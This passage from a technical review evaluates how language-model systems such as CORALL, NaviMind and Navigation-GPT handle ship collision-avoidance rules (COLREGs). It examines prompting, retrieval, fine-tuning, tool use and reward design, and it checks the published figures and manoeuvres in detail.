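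The model's answers have separate faults. In problem 1, the TCPA is negative, which means the closest approach has already passed, but the model still reported a critical risk, stated that immediate action was required and ordered a turn to starboard. The risk index is partly responsible because it uses the absolute value of TCPA, so a ship that passed nine seconds ago scores the same as one that will pass in nine seconds. A second version of the formula in the same paper applies *f* to the signed TCPA, which is worse because every target that has passed keeps the maximum TCPA score indefinitely. But the model also received the TCPA itself, and an officer would have understood the minus sign.

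Turning to starboard at that moment was probably harmless. If the minus sign is a misprint, however, the system ordered its turn nine seconds before the closest approach, which is more troubling because the simulated ship takes about 30 seconds to respond substantially to its rudder.

In problems 7 and 22, the model's explanations attach numbers to the wrong ship, so an officer who relied on them would look at the wrong ship. The input for problem 7 gives vessel 1 a risk of 0.65 and a range of 0.48 miles, but the explanation gives those values for the second vessel. In problem 22, the explanation gives vessel 3 the range of 0.47 miles and DCPA of 0.345 miles that belong to vessel 1. The researchers' description of that moment puts vessel 3 at 0.50 miles with a DCPA of 0.39 miles. This looks like a real error by the model, though a slip in preparing the figure could also explain it.

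The model may also have cited the wrong rule in problem 7, where it treated the second vessel as crossing under Rule 15. The starting positions and headings that Agyei and colleagues list put the own ship 23.3° abaft that vessel's beam. A ship approaching from more than 22.5° abaft the beam is overtaking, and Rule 13 requires an officer in doubt to assume that the ship is overtaking. Agyei and colleagues also label the encounter a crossing, and regard the 22.5° boundary as guidance for the model's judgement. The own ship must give way under either rule, so the error did not change the manoeuvre. If the vessel had approached at the same angle from port, the same error would have reversed the own ship's duty, as in the earlier example of a slower ship to port.

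### Retrieving the relevant rule

Some newer systems search a database of regulations and add only the relevant passages to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This is hardly necessary for the collision rules alone, since Part B is short enough to include in full. It becomes useful when the database also covers buoys, local regulations and manuals.

In NaviMind, the retrieval system in *WaterVideoQA*, a small model first sorts each question about a video. Simple ones, such as whether there is a boat ahead, skip the regulations entirely. For a harder question, a second model writes a description of the scene. NaviMind combines the question and the description, turns them into a vector **q**, and compares it with the vector **k** of each passage by cosine similarity:

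$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{k}\rVert}$$

The passages with the highest values go into the prompt of a larger model, which writes the answer. Including the description helps because a question such as "What should we do now?" does not indicate which rule is relevant. However, an error in the description can retrieve the wrong rule. Matching by similar wording can also miss a legally relevant rule. A description of a ship crossing from starboard should bring up Rule 15 but may not bring up Rule 18, which reverses the duty if the own ship is trawling.

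Another model then scores the answer against the retrieved passages. If the score is too low, NaviMind retrieves more passages and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. After the last attempt, it returns the answer even if the score is still too low, so the check can improve answers but doesn't enforce the rules.

Without fine-tuning, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.456 on the benchmark by itself and 0.535 as the main model in NaviMind. This useful gain comes from the whole system, including the scene descriptions and repeated attempts. Removing the reasoning stage, which combines those descriptions with the retrieved rules, reduced performance the most, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the rules. Questions about what the vessel should do remained the hardest. The largest version of NaviMind scored 0.434 on them and 0.531 on questions about navigation knowledge.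 It took almost 20 seconds per answer, which is acceptable for a decision made many minutes ahead but far too slow for CORALL's loop.

In *Deploying Efficient LLM Agents on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), Ren, Chen and Weng isolated the effect of retrieval more cleanly by testing their model, MARTIAN, with and without retrieved passages. They had already fine-tuned it on maritime material, and they tested it on multiple-choice questions for officers of the watch.

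| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 73.23% | 81.16% |
| COLREGs questions | 78.53% | 77.36% |

Retrieval helped considerably overall, but not with the collision rules. Ren and colleagues propose that the added passages supply missing facts but also introduce irrelevant material that interferes with reasoning. The chart experiment by Pyo and colleagues, in which one true but irrelevant fact reduced accuracy to chance, makes this plausible. However, the drop of 1.17 percentage points is weak evidence of harm, because it would amount to only three or four answers in a set of 300 questions.

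The lack of any gain is more informative. A model that has already learned the text of Rule 15 gains little from seeing it again, so its remaining mistakes are more likely to come from misjudging where each ship is or which rule takes precedence. Retrieval should help more with rules the model has rarely seen, such as the by-laws of a small port.

### What a stated rule can secure

Writing a rule into the prompt lets people check it. For example, anyone who knows Rule 13 can find the mistake in the definition of overtaking by reading the paper. The prompt can also supply information missing from the training text, such as a company's minimum passing distance, and require answers in a format other software can process.

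Writing the rules into the prompt cannot ensure that the model follows them. GPT-4 kept its course and speed although three critical limits had passed, and GPT-4.1 Nano called for immediate action against a ship that was moving away. Both models are now old, and the best current ones would probably avoid these particular mistakes. But a newer model's answers would still go unchecked, because neither of the systems that used these models has a published procedure that compares the answer with the rule before the ship acts on it. CORALL's diagram does show a "decision validation" stage, but the algorithm in the paper goes straight from the model's answer to the direction of the turn.

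These experiments also do not establish how much of the good behaviour the stated rules produced. A direct test would run the same encounters with the full rules, with no rules, and with an altered rule, such as one requiring ships meeting head-on to turn to port. A model that still turned to starboard would be following its training rather than the prompt. That would be reassuring in the open sea, where the training text and the law agree, but a serious weakness in a harbour whose special rules differ from the COLREGs, because the prompt may be the model's only source for those rules.

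## Does fine-tuning on expert decisions build the rules in?

Rules in a prompt compete with what the model learned in its original training. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights until its answers resemble decisions that experienced captains approve. Navigation-GPT, the best-documented attempt at this for collision avoidance, fine-tuned its smaller model on such decisions before using it to advise a simulated ship.

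### What the training adjusts

Each training example pairs a prompt *x*, here the description of an encounter, with an approved answer of *T* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*_T. For every token, the model calculates the probability of the right one, given the prompt and the answer so far. Training changes the weights to reduce the average loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

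The loss measures how closely the model reproduces the approved text. The COLREGs affect the loss only through that text, and a token that decides the direction of a turn has the same weight as a comma. Suppose one token in a 100-token answer decides between right and left. A model that gives the correct word a probability of 90% will turn the wrong way ten times as often as one that gives it 99%. But their average losses per token differ by ln(0.99/0.90)/100, or about 0.001, which a developer watching the training curve would hardly notice.

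Ma and colleagues used the method introduced in *LoRA* (2021). For an input **z**, a layer with frozen weights *W*₀ computes

$$\mathbf{h} = W_0\mathbf{z} + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\mathbf{z}$$

The rank *r* is the inner dimension that *B* and *A* share, and α scales the update. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. Navigation-GPT uses a rank of 8 and an α of 32, which under this convention multiplies the update by four.

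For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable numbers and a third of the memory. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that training software normally stores two running averages for each number it adjusts. Freezing most of the weights therefore saves that space as well. After training, developers can add the update to *W*₀, and the tuned model then runs as fast as the original. They can also keep several updates for one base model. Navigation-GPT has one for recognising the encounter type and another for choosing the manoeuvre.

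### The captains' examples

The examples come from data that Wuhan University of Technology collected in coastal waters in 2024, using AIS, radar and cameras. Ma and colleagues say the 500 ships travelled 27 kilometres in total. That would be 54 metres per ship, so the figure is more likely the length of the waterway. Either way, the model learned from one small area.

The first dataset contains 5,000 moments from encounters, each with one of four labels: head-on, small-angle crossing from starboard, large-angle crossing from starboard, and crossing from port. There is no label for overtaking, so a classifier limited to these four might label a ship coming up from behind on the starboard side as a large-angle crossing. The own ship would then give way, although Rule 13 makes it the stand-on vessel. In a later simulation, Navigation-GPT recognised that another ship was overtaking it, but the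 paper doesn't explain where it learned that category.

Three of the four labels call for a turn to starboard, so a model that had learned little more than to turn right would often be correct. The printed head-on examples are also easy, with headings 1.4° and 2.0° from exactly opposite, so they don't show how the captains would have labelled a borderline case like *Kiveli* and *Afina I*.

The second dataset has 150,000 three-ship scenarios with avoidance decisions that captains "refined and validated". Even at one minute per scenario, checking them all would take one captain 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Ma and colleagues do not say how many captains took part or how they checked the decisions, so it is unclear how much expert judgement went into each example.

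The example they print from this set is the head-on meeting from the first section, which involves only one other ship. Its stated TCPA of 11.1 minutes should be about 9.4, so it gives the officer 18% more time than there is. The other ship's bearing of 355.4° must be relative to the own ship's bow, because a compass bearing of 355.4° would put it on the starboard beam. Its compass bearing is therefore 265.0°. In (east, north) components, the relative position **p** is (−1.466, −0.128) nautical miles and the relative velocity **v** is (9.395, 0.247) knots. These give the shorter TCPA and a DCPA of 0.09 miles, which agrees with the stated 0.1.

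The approved answer repeats the 11.1 minutes given in the prompt, so training on it teaches the model to copy the number. This is harmless as long as an ordinary program supplies the right value, but it doesn't teach the model to notice a wrong one. The prompt also states the encounter type, so an error by the classifier would pass straight into the decision.

The answer gives the type of encounter and both ships' duties before the heading, so the model can base the manoeuvre on them. CORALL's model, by contrast, had to choose its action before explaining it.

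The approved turn is 24.4° to starboard, from 269.6° to 294°. It would raise the DCPA to 0.37 miles if the other ship held its course, or to 0.69 miles if the other ship made an equal turn. This may well be good seamanship for two slow ships in a channel. But the turn is smaller than the 30° that common practice often requires, and it comes 9.4 minutes before the closest approach, about half the average lead time in the Norwegian traffic data. A model trained on many such examples would learn a local meaning of "early and substantial" and could apply it to faster ships in open water.

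### Training and review

The smaller model in Navigation-GPT is Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba with seven billion weights. Ma and colleagues used four A100 graphics processors to train it for 3 hours and 15 minutes on encounter types and 7 hours and 42 minutes on decisions. They specify two passes through each dataset in batches of 32 examples.

These settings do not fit the reported results. At 32 examples per step, two passes through 5,000 examples take 313 steps, but training reportedly converged after 350. Two passes through the 150,000 decisions take 9,375 steps, but training reportedly converged after 1,150, having used 36,800 scenarios, about a quarter of the set. If the printed batch size is right, most of the examples may have added little. That could be because many were successive moments of the same encounters, or because the falling loss mainly reflected the model learning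 the standard phrases.

Captains then judged whether 500 randomly chosen outputs were reasonable, but the paper gives no pass rate. Even if they had approved all 500, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, by the formula for clean records. Ma and colleagues also do not describe how they separated training scenarios from test scenarios. If they split them at random, moments a few seconds apart could have ended up in both sets, and the model would have been tested on situations almost identical to ones in its training data.

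### How the trained system steered

The simulations used a model of a 305-metre tanker. In each two-ship test, the target kept its course and speed, even when the rules required it to act.

| Encounter | Own ship's action | Avoidance starts | Avoidance complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, target ahead | Turns to starboard | 120 s | 280 s |
| Head-on, target slightly to starboard | Turns to starboard | 99 s | 460 s |
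| Crossing from starboard, small angle | Turns to starboard | Not given | 454 s |
| Crossing from starboard, large angle | Makes a larger turn to starboard | 287 s | 640 s |
| Crossing from port | Holds its course, then turns to starboard | 355 s | 516 s |
| Overtaken on the starboard side | Holds its course, then turns to port | 92 s | 250 s |

Every turn was in an appropriate direction. The crossing from port is the most encouraging result, because a program that always turned to starboard at once would have failed it. The own ship first held its course, as Rule 17 requires, and acted only after the target failed to give way. It then turned to starboard, avoiding the port turn that the rule warns against. However, the published account doesn't give the distance or TCPA when it acted, so a reader cannot tell whether it waited too long. The system may also have held its course only because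 its risk alarm had not yet gone off.

In the first head-on test, however, the ships came within 0.16 nautical miles (296 metres) of each other, which is less than the length of either ship. Ma and colleagues describe the conditions as an emergency and count the result as a successful avoidance, but few officers would consider 296 metres the "safe distance" that Rule 8 requires.

The ships came even closer in the overtaking test, for which Ma and colleagues print two of the system's outputs. In the first, the other ship is almost directly astern at 0.43 miles, with a DCPA of 0.428 miles and a TCPA of 6.6 minutes. In the second, it is 0.1 miles away (185 metres, less than two-thirds of a ship's length), with a DCPA of 0.039 miles and a TCPA of 7.4 minutes.

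The figures in these outputs also contradict one another. Each set implies a relative speed of about one knot or less, but the gap shrank by 0.33 miles between the two outputs. Both outputs seem to fall between 92 and 250 seconds into the test, so the relative speed would have to be at least 7.5 knots. At least one value the system was using must have been wrong, and the fine-tuned model repeated the values without comment.

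Its first output also gets the reasoning backwards. The reason given for the own ship to turn is that the own ship's action alone cannot remove the danger. Under Rule 17, the reason is that the *other* ship's action alone is not enough. The larger model corrected this in its review. The error may come partly from translation, but a similar sentence appears in one of the three-ship tests, which suggests a stock phrase. A model can learn such a phrase, and the turn that usually follows it, without learning how the two are connected.

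In the three-ship test with reported starting positions, both targets approach from starboard, at about 29° and 49° off the bow, so the own ship must give way to both and can do so with a single turn to starboard. The test shows that the system can handle two targets, but it does not include a conflict in which the rules require the own ship to turn for one target and hold its course for the other.

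None of the two-ship tests covers the own ship overtaking another. Ma and colleagues also do not report results for the same encounters with Qwen2-7B before fine-tuning. Without that comparison, the simulations cannot show how much of the good steering came from the captains' examples, because the complete system also includes a much larger model and several calculation tools.

### Nine decisions in ten

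*Dual large language model core-driven adaptive framework for ship navigation agents* (Ma, Wang and Chen, 2025), a later version of the work published in the *Chinese Journal of Ship Research*, gives the missing totals. It reports a collision-avoidance accuracy of 86% and a compliance rate of 90% for the system, now renamed Nav-DLLC. Both figures were well above those of other language models and of two traditional methods, one that searches short-term velocities and one that treats obstacles as repelling forces.

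This is better evidence than a handful of successful tracks, but it also shows the limits of training, since one result in ten broke the rules. If both rates cover the same tests, at least 4% of the results followed the rules but failed the accuracy measure, so following the rules did not always mean avoiding the other ship.

If the 90% refers to separate decisions and errors are independent, an encounter with five decisions would be fully compliant only 59% of the time. Errors within one encounter are probably related, which would raise that figure, but the rate for a whole manoeuvre could still be well below 90%.

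### Rare encounters

A fine-tuned model does best on encounters that resemble many of its training examples, and some kinds of encounter are much rarer than others in real traffic. If one kind made up one scenario in 10,000, a dataset of 150,000 would contain about 15 examples of it, which would have almost no influence on the average loss. A random sample of 500 outputs would have a 5% chance of including one, so the captains' review would probably miss a model that always got it wrong. Conventional programs handle common encounters most easily. A language model's judgement would be most useful in difficult cases, such as when a ship has incompatible duties towards two others, but these are the cases with the fewest examples to imitate.

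A model's mistakes can also put the ship in situations that the training examples rarely cover. Captains who act in good time seldom come within 200 metres of another tanker, so their decisions provide few examples of what to do at that distance. A model that turns slightly too late reaches positions that the captains avoided, and its next answer is then less reliable. Developers can add examples of recovering from bad positions to the training data, but they have to anticipate which mistakes the model will make.

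Fine-tuning would also reproduce any informal customs that the captains follow instead of the COLREGs. For these reasons, imitation can make compliance likely in familiar traffic but cannot rule out a violation. Training can make the word "port" very improbable when another vessel is crossing from starboard, but it does not reduce the probability to zero.

### What developers gain

Fine-tuning still has good practical benefits. The most obvious is more consistent wording, which matters when other software has to extract a heading from the answer. When Ma and colleagues replaced their small model with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that had no maritime training, its answers were inconsistently structured and their wording often did not follow nautical usage.

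The small model was also faster than DeepSeek's, taking about 15 seconds per decision instead of 58. The journal version gives 11.13 seconds for the small model, in which time a ship at ten knots travels 57 metres. Not all of this gain comes from fine-tuning, because DeepSeek's model is more than four times as large and writes out long chains of reasoning. But fine-tuning on examples can teach a small model to give a usable answer without writing out its reasoning at length.

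A small model can also run on board, where the internet connection may fail. At two bytes per weight, Qwen2-7B needs about 14 gigabytes of memory. But Navigation-GPT's controller has 72 billion weights and needs about 144 gigabytes, so the complete system is much harder to install on a ship than the decision model alone.

Cost is another argument for fine-tuning. *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) estimates that continuous monitoring of ship traffic with large models could cost thousands of dollars a day. The researchers used large models once, to write training examples, and then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on them. That model analyses traffic but does not choose manoeuvres. The same method would be riskier for collision avoidance, because the small model would learn the larger models' mistakes about the COLREGs unless someone checked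 the examples.

### Other maritime models

MARTIAN, the shipboard model, was trained on 21,800 verified examples that include the reasoning behind each answer. *Deploying Efficient LLM Agents on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* reports that it scored higher on COLREGs questions than Qwen-2.5, a general-purpose model with five times as many parameters, so specialised training can make up for a considerable difference in size. A comparison with the same 14-billion-parameter model before that training would isolate the effect better. More than a fifth of MARTIAN's answers were still wrong, and answering a multiple-choice question does not require the model to complete a manoeuvre.

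Llamarine, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, was trained first on maritime texts and then on answering questions. AI Alliance, a group of AI companies and research institutions, lists the texts as 117 textbooks, on subjects that include the COLREGs, and 901 research papers. The second stage used 56,257 examples, for which other language models wrote the questions from keywords, reference texts and samples of what people ask. This training material covers much more than data from a single Chinese waterway could. But the questions describe imagined situations, and a textbook explanation of Rule 17 does not show how long captains actually wait for another ship to give way before they act.

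Another Chinese team took its examples from real traffic. *Research on the application of large language models for ship navigation decision-making* describes a model that learned from encounters in AIS records. It works through each one in three stages: understanding the scene, analysing it and choosing an action. The researchers measured its choices with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of the model's "turn right" answers that are correct, for example) and recall *R* (the share of actual right turns that it identifies):

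$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score was 0.92 for changes of direction and 0.82 for changes of speed, and planned tracks were off by less than 10 metres. These are good results for reproducing what ships did, but they measure compliance only if the recorded ships complied, which is no more certain here than in the Norwegian traffic data.

### Rewards for following the rules

Unlike imitation, which requires an approved answer for every encounter, reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the outcome. A program can therefore practise on encounters that no captain has supplied an answer for, but the score can leave out the rules.

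Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, left the COLREGs out of training. Their program, which is not a language model, steers a simulated two-metre boat. It earns 200 points for reaching its goal and loses 300 for a collision or 50 for running out of time. Smaller rewards and penalties cover progress, predicted danger, detours and jerky steering. The COLREGs enter after training, when a separate correction layer nudges the boat to starboard if it meets another vessel head-on or one crosses from starboard. The layer also limits unsafe commands.

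Across 1,600 scenarios with three to ten target ships, the corrected program reached its goal in 93.63% of runs but complied with the rules in only 52.26% of head-on and give-way crossing events. To count as compliant, a manoeuvre had to be timely and substantial, keep a safe distance, resolve the encounter and pass on a valid side. The correction raised compliance by only about three percentage points, from 48.98%. The boats shared a square 16 boat lengths across, so full compliance may often have been impossible. Still, the program evidently learned to avoid collisions without learning to avoid them in the way the rules prescribe.

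*Sim2Sea* (2026) adds the rules to the reward in a baseline program, which receives a fixed bonus for every action that complies with the COLREGs. The main system instead uses velocity obstacles to remove dangerous actions from the list of choices, and it learned faster and performed better in the end. This favours blocking dangerous actions over rewarding compliant ones as a way to achieve safety. Unlike the open-sea tests described earlier, the comparison does not measure obedience to the rules, because velocity obstacles on their own contain no rule about who gives way.

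A program trained with a bonus for compliance can still learn to break a rule when a shortcut earns more than the bonus. A bonus at every step could even favour prolonging an encounter, since a longer one allows more compliant actions. The designer also needs a program that can recognise compliance, and *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review from November, lists turning the COLREGs into algorithms as a continuing challenge.

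The same approach can train language models. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ShipTraj-R1*, applied a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to a model that predicts ships' tracks. No published work seems to have used it with a reward for COLREGs compliance, but the method would suit the task. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a program gives each a score *r*ᵢ, and training makes the better ones more likely according to their advantage:

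$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

A simulator could score each manoeuvre proposed for an encounter by carrying it out and applying the tests for timing, size and direction. Developers could then include as many overtaking, stand-on and multi-ship encounters as they wanted, which would fill some of the gaps in Navigation-GPT's data.

The formula also implies that the last violations would be hard to remove. If all the answers in a group receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Suppose the score depends only on compliance and the model breaks the rule in 1% of its answers. With eight answers per prompt, 92% of the groups would contain no violation, so the model would learn nothing from them. That share would rise as violations became rarer.

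## What changes when the calculations are handed to tools?

Some of the mistakes that remain after training are in arithmetic, which a language model doesn't need to do. An ordinary program can calculate DCPA exactly in a fraction of a second. Navigation-GPT uses tools for such calculations, and Ma and colleagues also ran two general-purpose models with and without the tools.

### Thought, action, observation

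Navigation-GPT uses a method from *ReAct* (2022), short for "reasoning and acting", in which a model alternates between writing out its reasoning and calling tools. The model in control is Qwen2-72B, which has 72 billion weights. Ma and colleagues describe its options at each step as

$$\hat{A} = L \cup A$$

*L* is everything the model can write, and *A* is the set of tools. A *thought* is a piece of reasoning from *L*, which adds text to the record but has no effect outside it. An *action* runs a tool from *A*, and the result comes back as an *observation*. The model bases its next step on the whole record of observations and actions so far:

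$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

In the crossing from the first section, the controller might start with the thought that it needs to know which ships are nearby, and call the tool that reads the sensors. The observation would describe a ship 4.2 miles away on a bearing of 045°. The controller would then call the DCPA tool, which would return a closest approach of zero miles in 15 minutes. It would continue in this way until it had enough information to advise the officer. Every observation stays in the record, so a wrong one can affect all the later steps.

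*ReAct* tested alternating between reasoning and action on questions that a model could answer by looking things up in Wikipedia. This method did better than acting without written reasoning and about as well as reasoning without tools, and combining it with the latter worked best. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that alternating explains the gains. In its experiments, they came from worked examples that closely resembled the task. Trivial changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, could alter the results.

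The alternation may not matter much for collision avoidance, because every decision needs the same few calculations. A fixed script can run them each time and put the results in the prompt, as CORALL's software does, whereas a model that chooses its own tool calls can omit one. Letting the model choose is more useful when the information needed varies, such as when a turn would take the ship towards shallow water and the model should check the chart first.

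### Which tools calculate and which decide

Ma and colleagues describe all five tools as "hard-coded", but two of them get their answers from a language model.

| Tool | Source of its answer |
|---|---|
| Sensor data | Radar, AIS and cameras |
| DCPA and TCPA | A formula |
| Collision risk | Apparently ordinary software |
| Encounter type | A language model |
| Avoidance manoeuvre | A language model |

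The tools make the measurements reliable, but a language model, the fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, still decides which rule applies and which way to turn. The controller then reviews the advice. It receives the encounter type and the distance at the closest point of approach (DCPA) as lines of text, and the format doesn't show that the distance was calculated while the encounter type was the model's judgement.

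An ordinary program could also classify the encounter, using a cutoff for "nearly reciprocal" courses that an inspector could read.

### With and without the tools

The comparison used encounters with two target ships that kept their course and speed. The two general-purpose models were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model.

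Without tools, DeepSeek's model at first turned as the COLREGs require. But it miscalculated DCPA and other measures of risk, and kept recommending avoidance after the own ship had passed the targets. GPT-4o also misjudged the risk and recommended needless manoeuvres.

A model could easily make this mistake if it judges danger by distance. Suppose the own ship in the first section's crossing turns 30° to starboard, so that it passes 1.1 miles from the target. The ships are 1.3 miles apart both two minutes before the closest approach and two minutes after it. The sign of TCPA distinguishes the two situations, and an ordinary program calculates that sign correctly every time.

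Once their prompts included the tools' results, both models stopped making the unnecessary manoeuvres and headed for their destination. Ma and colleagues judge that they then performed about as well as the fine-tuned model. This suggests that much of the weakness of general-purpose models in such encounters comes from poor calculation rather than ignorance of the rules. It also suggests that having the numbers matters more than the loop, since DeepSeek's model improved when it received them in the scene description.

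The evidence is thin, however, because the paper shows only one or two tracks for each configuration and gives no success rates for this comparison. By the formula for clean records, one successful run rules out only failure rates above 95%. The toolset also includes the fine-tuned encounter classifier. If the prompts included its answers too, some of the improvement may have come from the classifier's training rather than the tools' arithmetic.

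A tool can put the right information in the prompt, but the model may still misread or ignore it. In one published example, the scene description stated that a target was on the port side, but DeepSeek's model placed it to starboard in its reasoning. In a crossing, this mistake would lead the model to treat a stand-on vessel as the give-way vessel. GPT-4o also made occasional errors of this general kind with the tools connected. CORALL's model received a negative TCPA, which means the closest point of approach had already passed, and still called for immediate action.

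Ma and colleagues' fine-tuned model repeated contradictory figures in the overtaking test, so their conclusion that it is free from such hallucinations is too strong.

DeepSeek's model took 58 seconds per decision on average, and Navigation-GPT took 15. A ship at 8 knots covers 239 metres in 58 seconds and 62 metres in 15. The Navigation-GPT paper attributes the 15 seconds to the whole method in one place and to the small model in another, so it is unclear whether the figure includes the controller's review.

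### Nobody calculated the result of the manoeuvre

The tools report how close the ships will come if nothing changes. An officer also needs to know how close they will come after the proposed manoeuvre, and one of Navigation-GPT's printed decisions shows why.

The own ship is heading 008.4° at 8 knots. A target 1,216 metres to port is heading 090° at the same speed, with a stated DCPA of 0.121 miles and a TCPA of 3.7 minutes. The fine-tuned model recommends turning right to 018° and slowing to 6 knots, and the controller agrees.

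The stated bearing is 290.3°. If it is relative to the bow, as in the training examples, the own ship will cross ahead of the target with a DCPA of 0.23 miles. Turning alone would raise this to 0.28 miles, but turning and slowing down would lower it to 0.16 miles, because slowing down lets the target catch up. The stated DCPA of 0.121 miles doesn't fit the bearing. If the stated DCPA is right and the bearing is wrong, and the own ship is still crossing ahead, turning and slowing down would bring the ships within 0.05 miles, or about 90 metres, of each other.

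These figures assume that the changes take effect instantly and that the target does not react. The simulated ship did avoid a collision, perhaps because a large tanker loses speed slowly. Still, two sensible-sounding instructions worked against each other, and the printed reasoning includes no recalculation of DCPA for the new course and speed, although the existing formula could be used for this. The turn, at less than 10°, is also far too small by common practice.

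With 3.7 minutes left, a model that takes 58 seconds to give advice uses up about a quarter of that time, and by then the positions in its prompt are out of date.

### The fishing nets

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that conventional programs could handle their head-on, crossing and overtaking tests, perhaps more efficiently. Their argument for using a language model therefore depends on situations that programmers have not foreseen.

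In two such tests, the controller responded in ways that nobody had programmed. In the first, the prompt included an extra sentence saying that a large area of fishing nets had suddenly appeared to starboard. The fine-tuned model recommended turning to starboard to avoid a target ship, but the controller rejected the turn because of the nets and recommended slowing down or stopping instead. In the second, the nets lay ahead and to starboard, and the controller replaced the smaller model's advice with a turn to port.

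A third test added an unexpected ship after 233 seconds, and the system made a new plan. This is less remarkable, because any program that keeps reading the radar would include the new ship in its next calculation.

The responses to the nets look like the seamanship that Rule 2 requires. A good officer would not steer into nets that could foul the propeller just because a turn to starboard is the usual response. Slowing down may also have complied with the other rules if the own ship was the give-way vessel in a crossing. Rule 16 requires a give-way vessel to keep well clear but does not specify a turn to starboard, and Rule 8 requires a ship to slow down or stop if necessary. If the own ship was the stand-on vessel, slowing down too early would have broken Rule 17.

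The turn to port is harder to defend. In a head-on meeting, it directly contradicts Rule 14, and Rule 2 excuses that only if it was necessary to avoid immediate danger. The controller had recommended slowing or stopping in the other test, so it should at least have evaluated those options here. A 305-metre tanker may have been unable to stop in time, but none of the five tools is described as calculating stopping distance. Weber and colleagues had similar doubts about AIM's port turn beside the shallows.

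The same tests can also be read as showing that the rule does not bind the final decision. One sentence in the prompt was enough to make the controller discard the rule-based advice. No program checked whether the nets existed, how far away they were or whether the ship could turn inside them. In the simulation, the researchers wrote the sentence, so it was true. On a real ship, the report of nets would come from a camera or another sensor, which might mistake floating weed for nets, and the controller could then discard the starboard turn because of that error.

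These two readings are compatible. Rule 2 calls for discretion, and a controller with discretion can depart from the usual manoeuvre for good or bad reasons. The tests show that Navigation-GPT can depart from it, but they don't show that it does so only when the law allows.

### How to tell seamanship from disobedience

A better experiment would keep the ships the same and vary the nets. The nets could lie to port, well beyond the turning area, or already astern, or the prompt could mention harmless seaweed instead. A reliable controller would reject the starboard turn only when the nets were in the way. If it also rejected the turn in the other versions, merely mentioning an obstacle would be enough to override the rule.

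Researchers could also use an ordinary program to search each encounter for a compliant manoeuvre, including slowing or stopping, that avoids both the ships and the nets. If one exists, a port turn would count as unnecessary. To show with 95% confidence that unjustified departures from the rules occur in fewer than about 1% of cases, they would need 299 independent runs with no such departure, drawn at random from the encounters of interest.

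Some cases would still need human judgement, and *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) shows how to collect it. The study tested models on 40 harbour scenes containing a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. At least 11 people rated the possible paths in each scene, and a path counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them accepted it. For the fishing nets, the raters should be experienced captains who don't know which system chose the manoeuvre.

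Their results are also a reason not to read too much into the decision to slow down. Models that had missed or misidentified the hazard sometimes still gave plausible general advice, such as to slow down or keep clear. Navigation-GPT's controller did mention the nets, so it had not missed them. But "slow down" is such common advice that it is only weak evidence that the controller weighed the nets against the approaching ship.

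### Letting a program propose the manoeuvres

Christensen and colleagues divide the work differently from Navigation-GPT. Ordinary software finds the water in a camera image, draws short paths that stay on it and numbers them. The language model picks one path or stops the boat, and a human operator can take over at any time. The model can still choose badly, but none of its options crosses a quay unless the software has mistaken the quay for water.

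The best configuration took the majority choice from three runs of GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting. It chose an acceptable path in 68% of the scenes (95% interval 52–80%). Always taking the path furthest to starboard was acceptable in 50% (35–65%), and staying put in 45%. The uncertainty is large because there were only 40 scenes. The model took about 16 seconds.

The models were better at describing a scene than at choosing a path. The best average score for recognising the hazard, explaining why it mattered and suggesting a general response was 0.87 out of 1. Christensen and colleagues identify going from understanding to a specific action as a major bottleneck. The scenes test reactions to unusual hazards rather than compliance with the COLREGs, and the software selects paths that stay on the water without checking whether they give way correctly.

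Tools can also decide how long each manoeuvre should last. In *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms* (Buchholz, Carlucho and Petillot, 2026), a language model chooses a sequence of steps such as "move forward" and "turn left", but not their durations. Another program uses a simulator, which combines equations of motion with a neural network that corrects their errors, to find the durations with the lowest score. The score is the final distance from the goal, plus a tenth of the route's length, plus a penalty of about 100 for each moment of the simulation that the vessel spends inside an obstacle. The penalty fades to almost nothing well away from obstacles. After each step, the program measures the vessel's position and adjusts the remaining durations without running the language model again.

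In a separate, more detailed simulator with waves and currents, a 16-kilogram boat avoided all collisions and finished 70–82% closer to its goals than with the language model's plan alone. The Navigation-GPT decision above lacked this kind of check. A simulation would have shown that slowing down undid the benefit of the turn.

But Buchholz and colleagues tested the surface boat on only five missions, around fixed obstacles, and the cost function ignores traffic rules. The program also cannot repair a wrong sequence of steps. If the language model chose to turn to port for a ship crossing from starboard, the program would search for the safest length of port turn. That turn might avoid a collision but still break Rule 15.

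### Charts and traffic as tools

Chart reading is a natural candidate for a tool because models read chart images poorly. Pyo and colleagues asked ten models for the exact meaning of chart symbols. No model got more than 0.6% right when the symbols appeared alone, or more than 7.3% when they appeared on a chart. The models often recognised a buoy but not its type, which can determine the side on which a ship should pass it.

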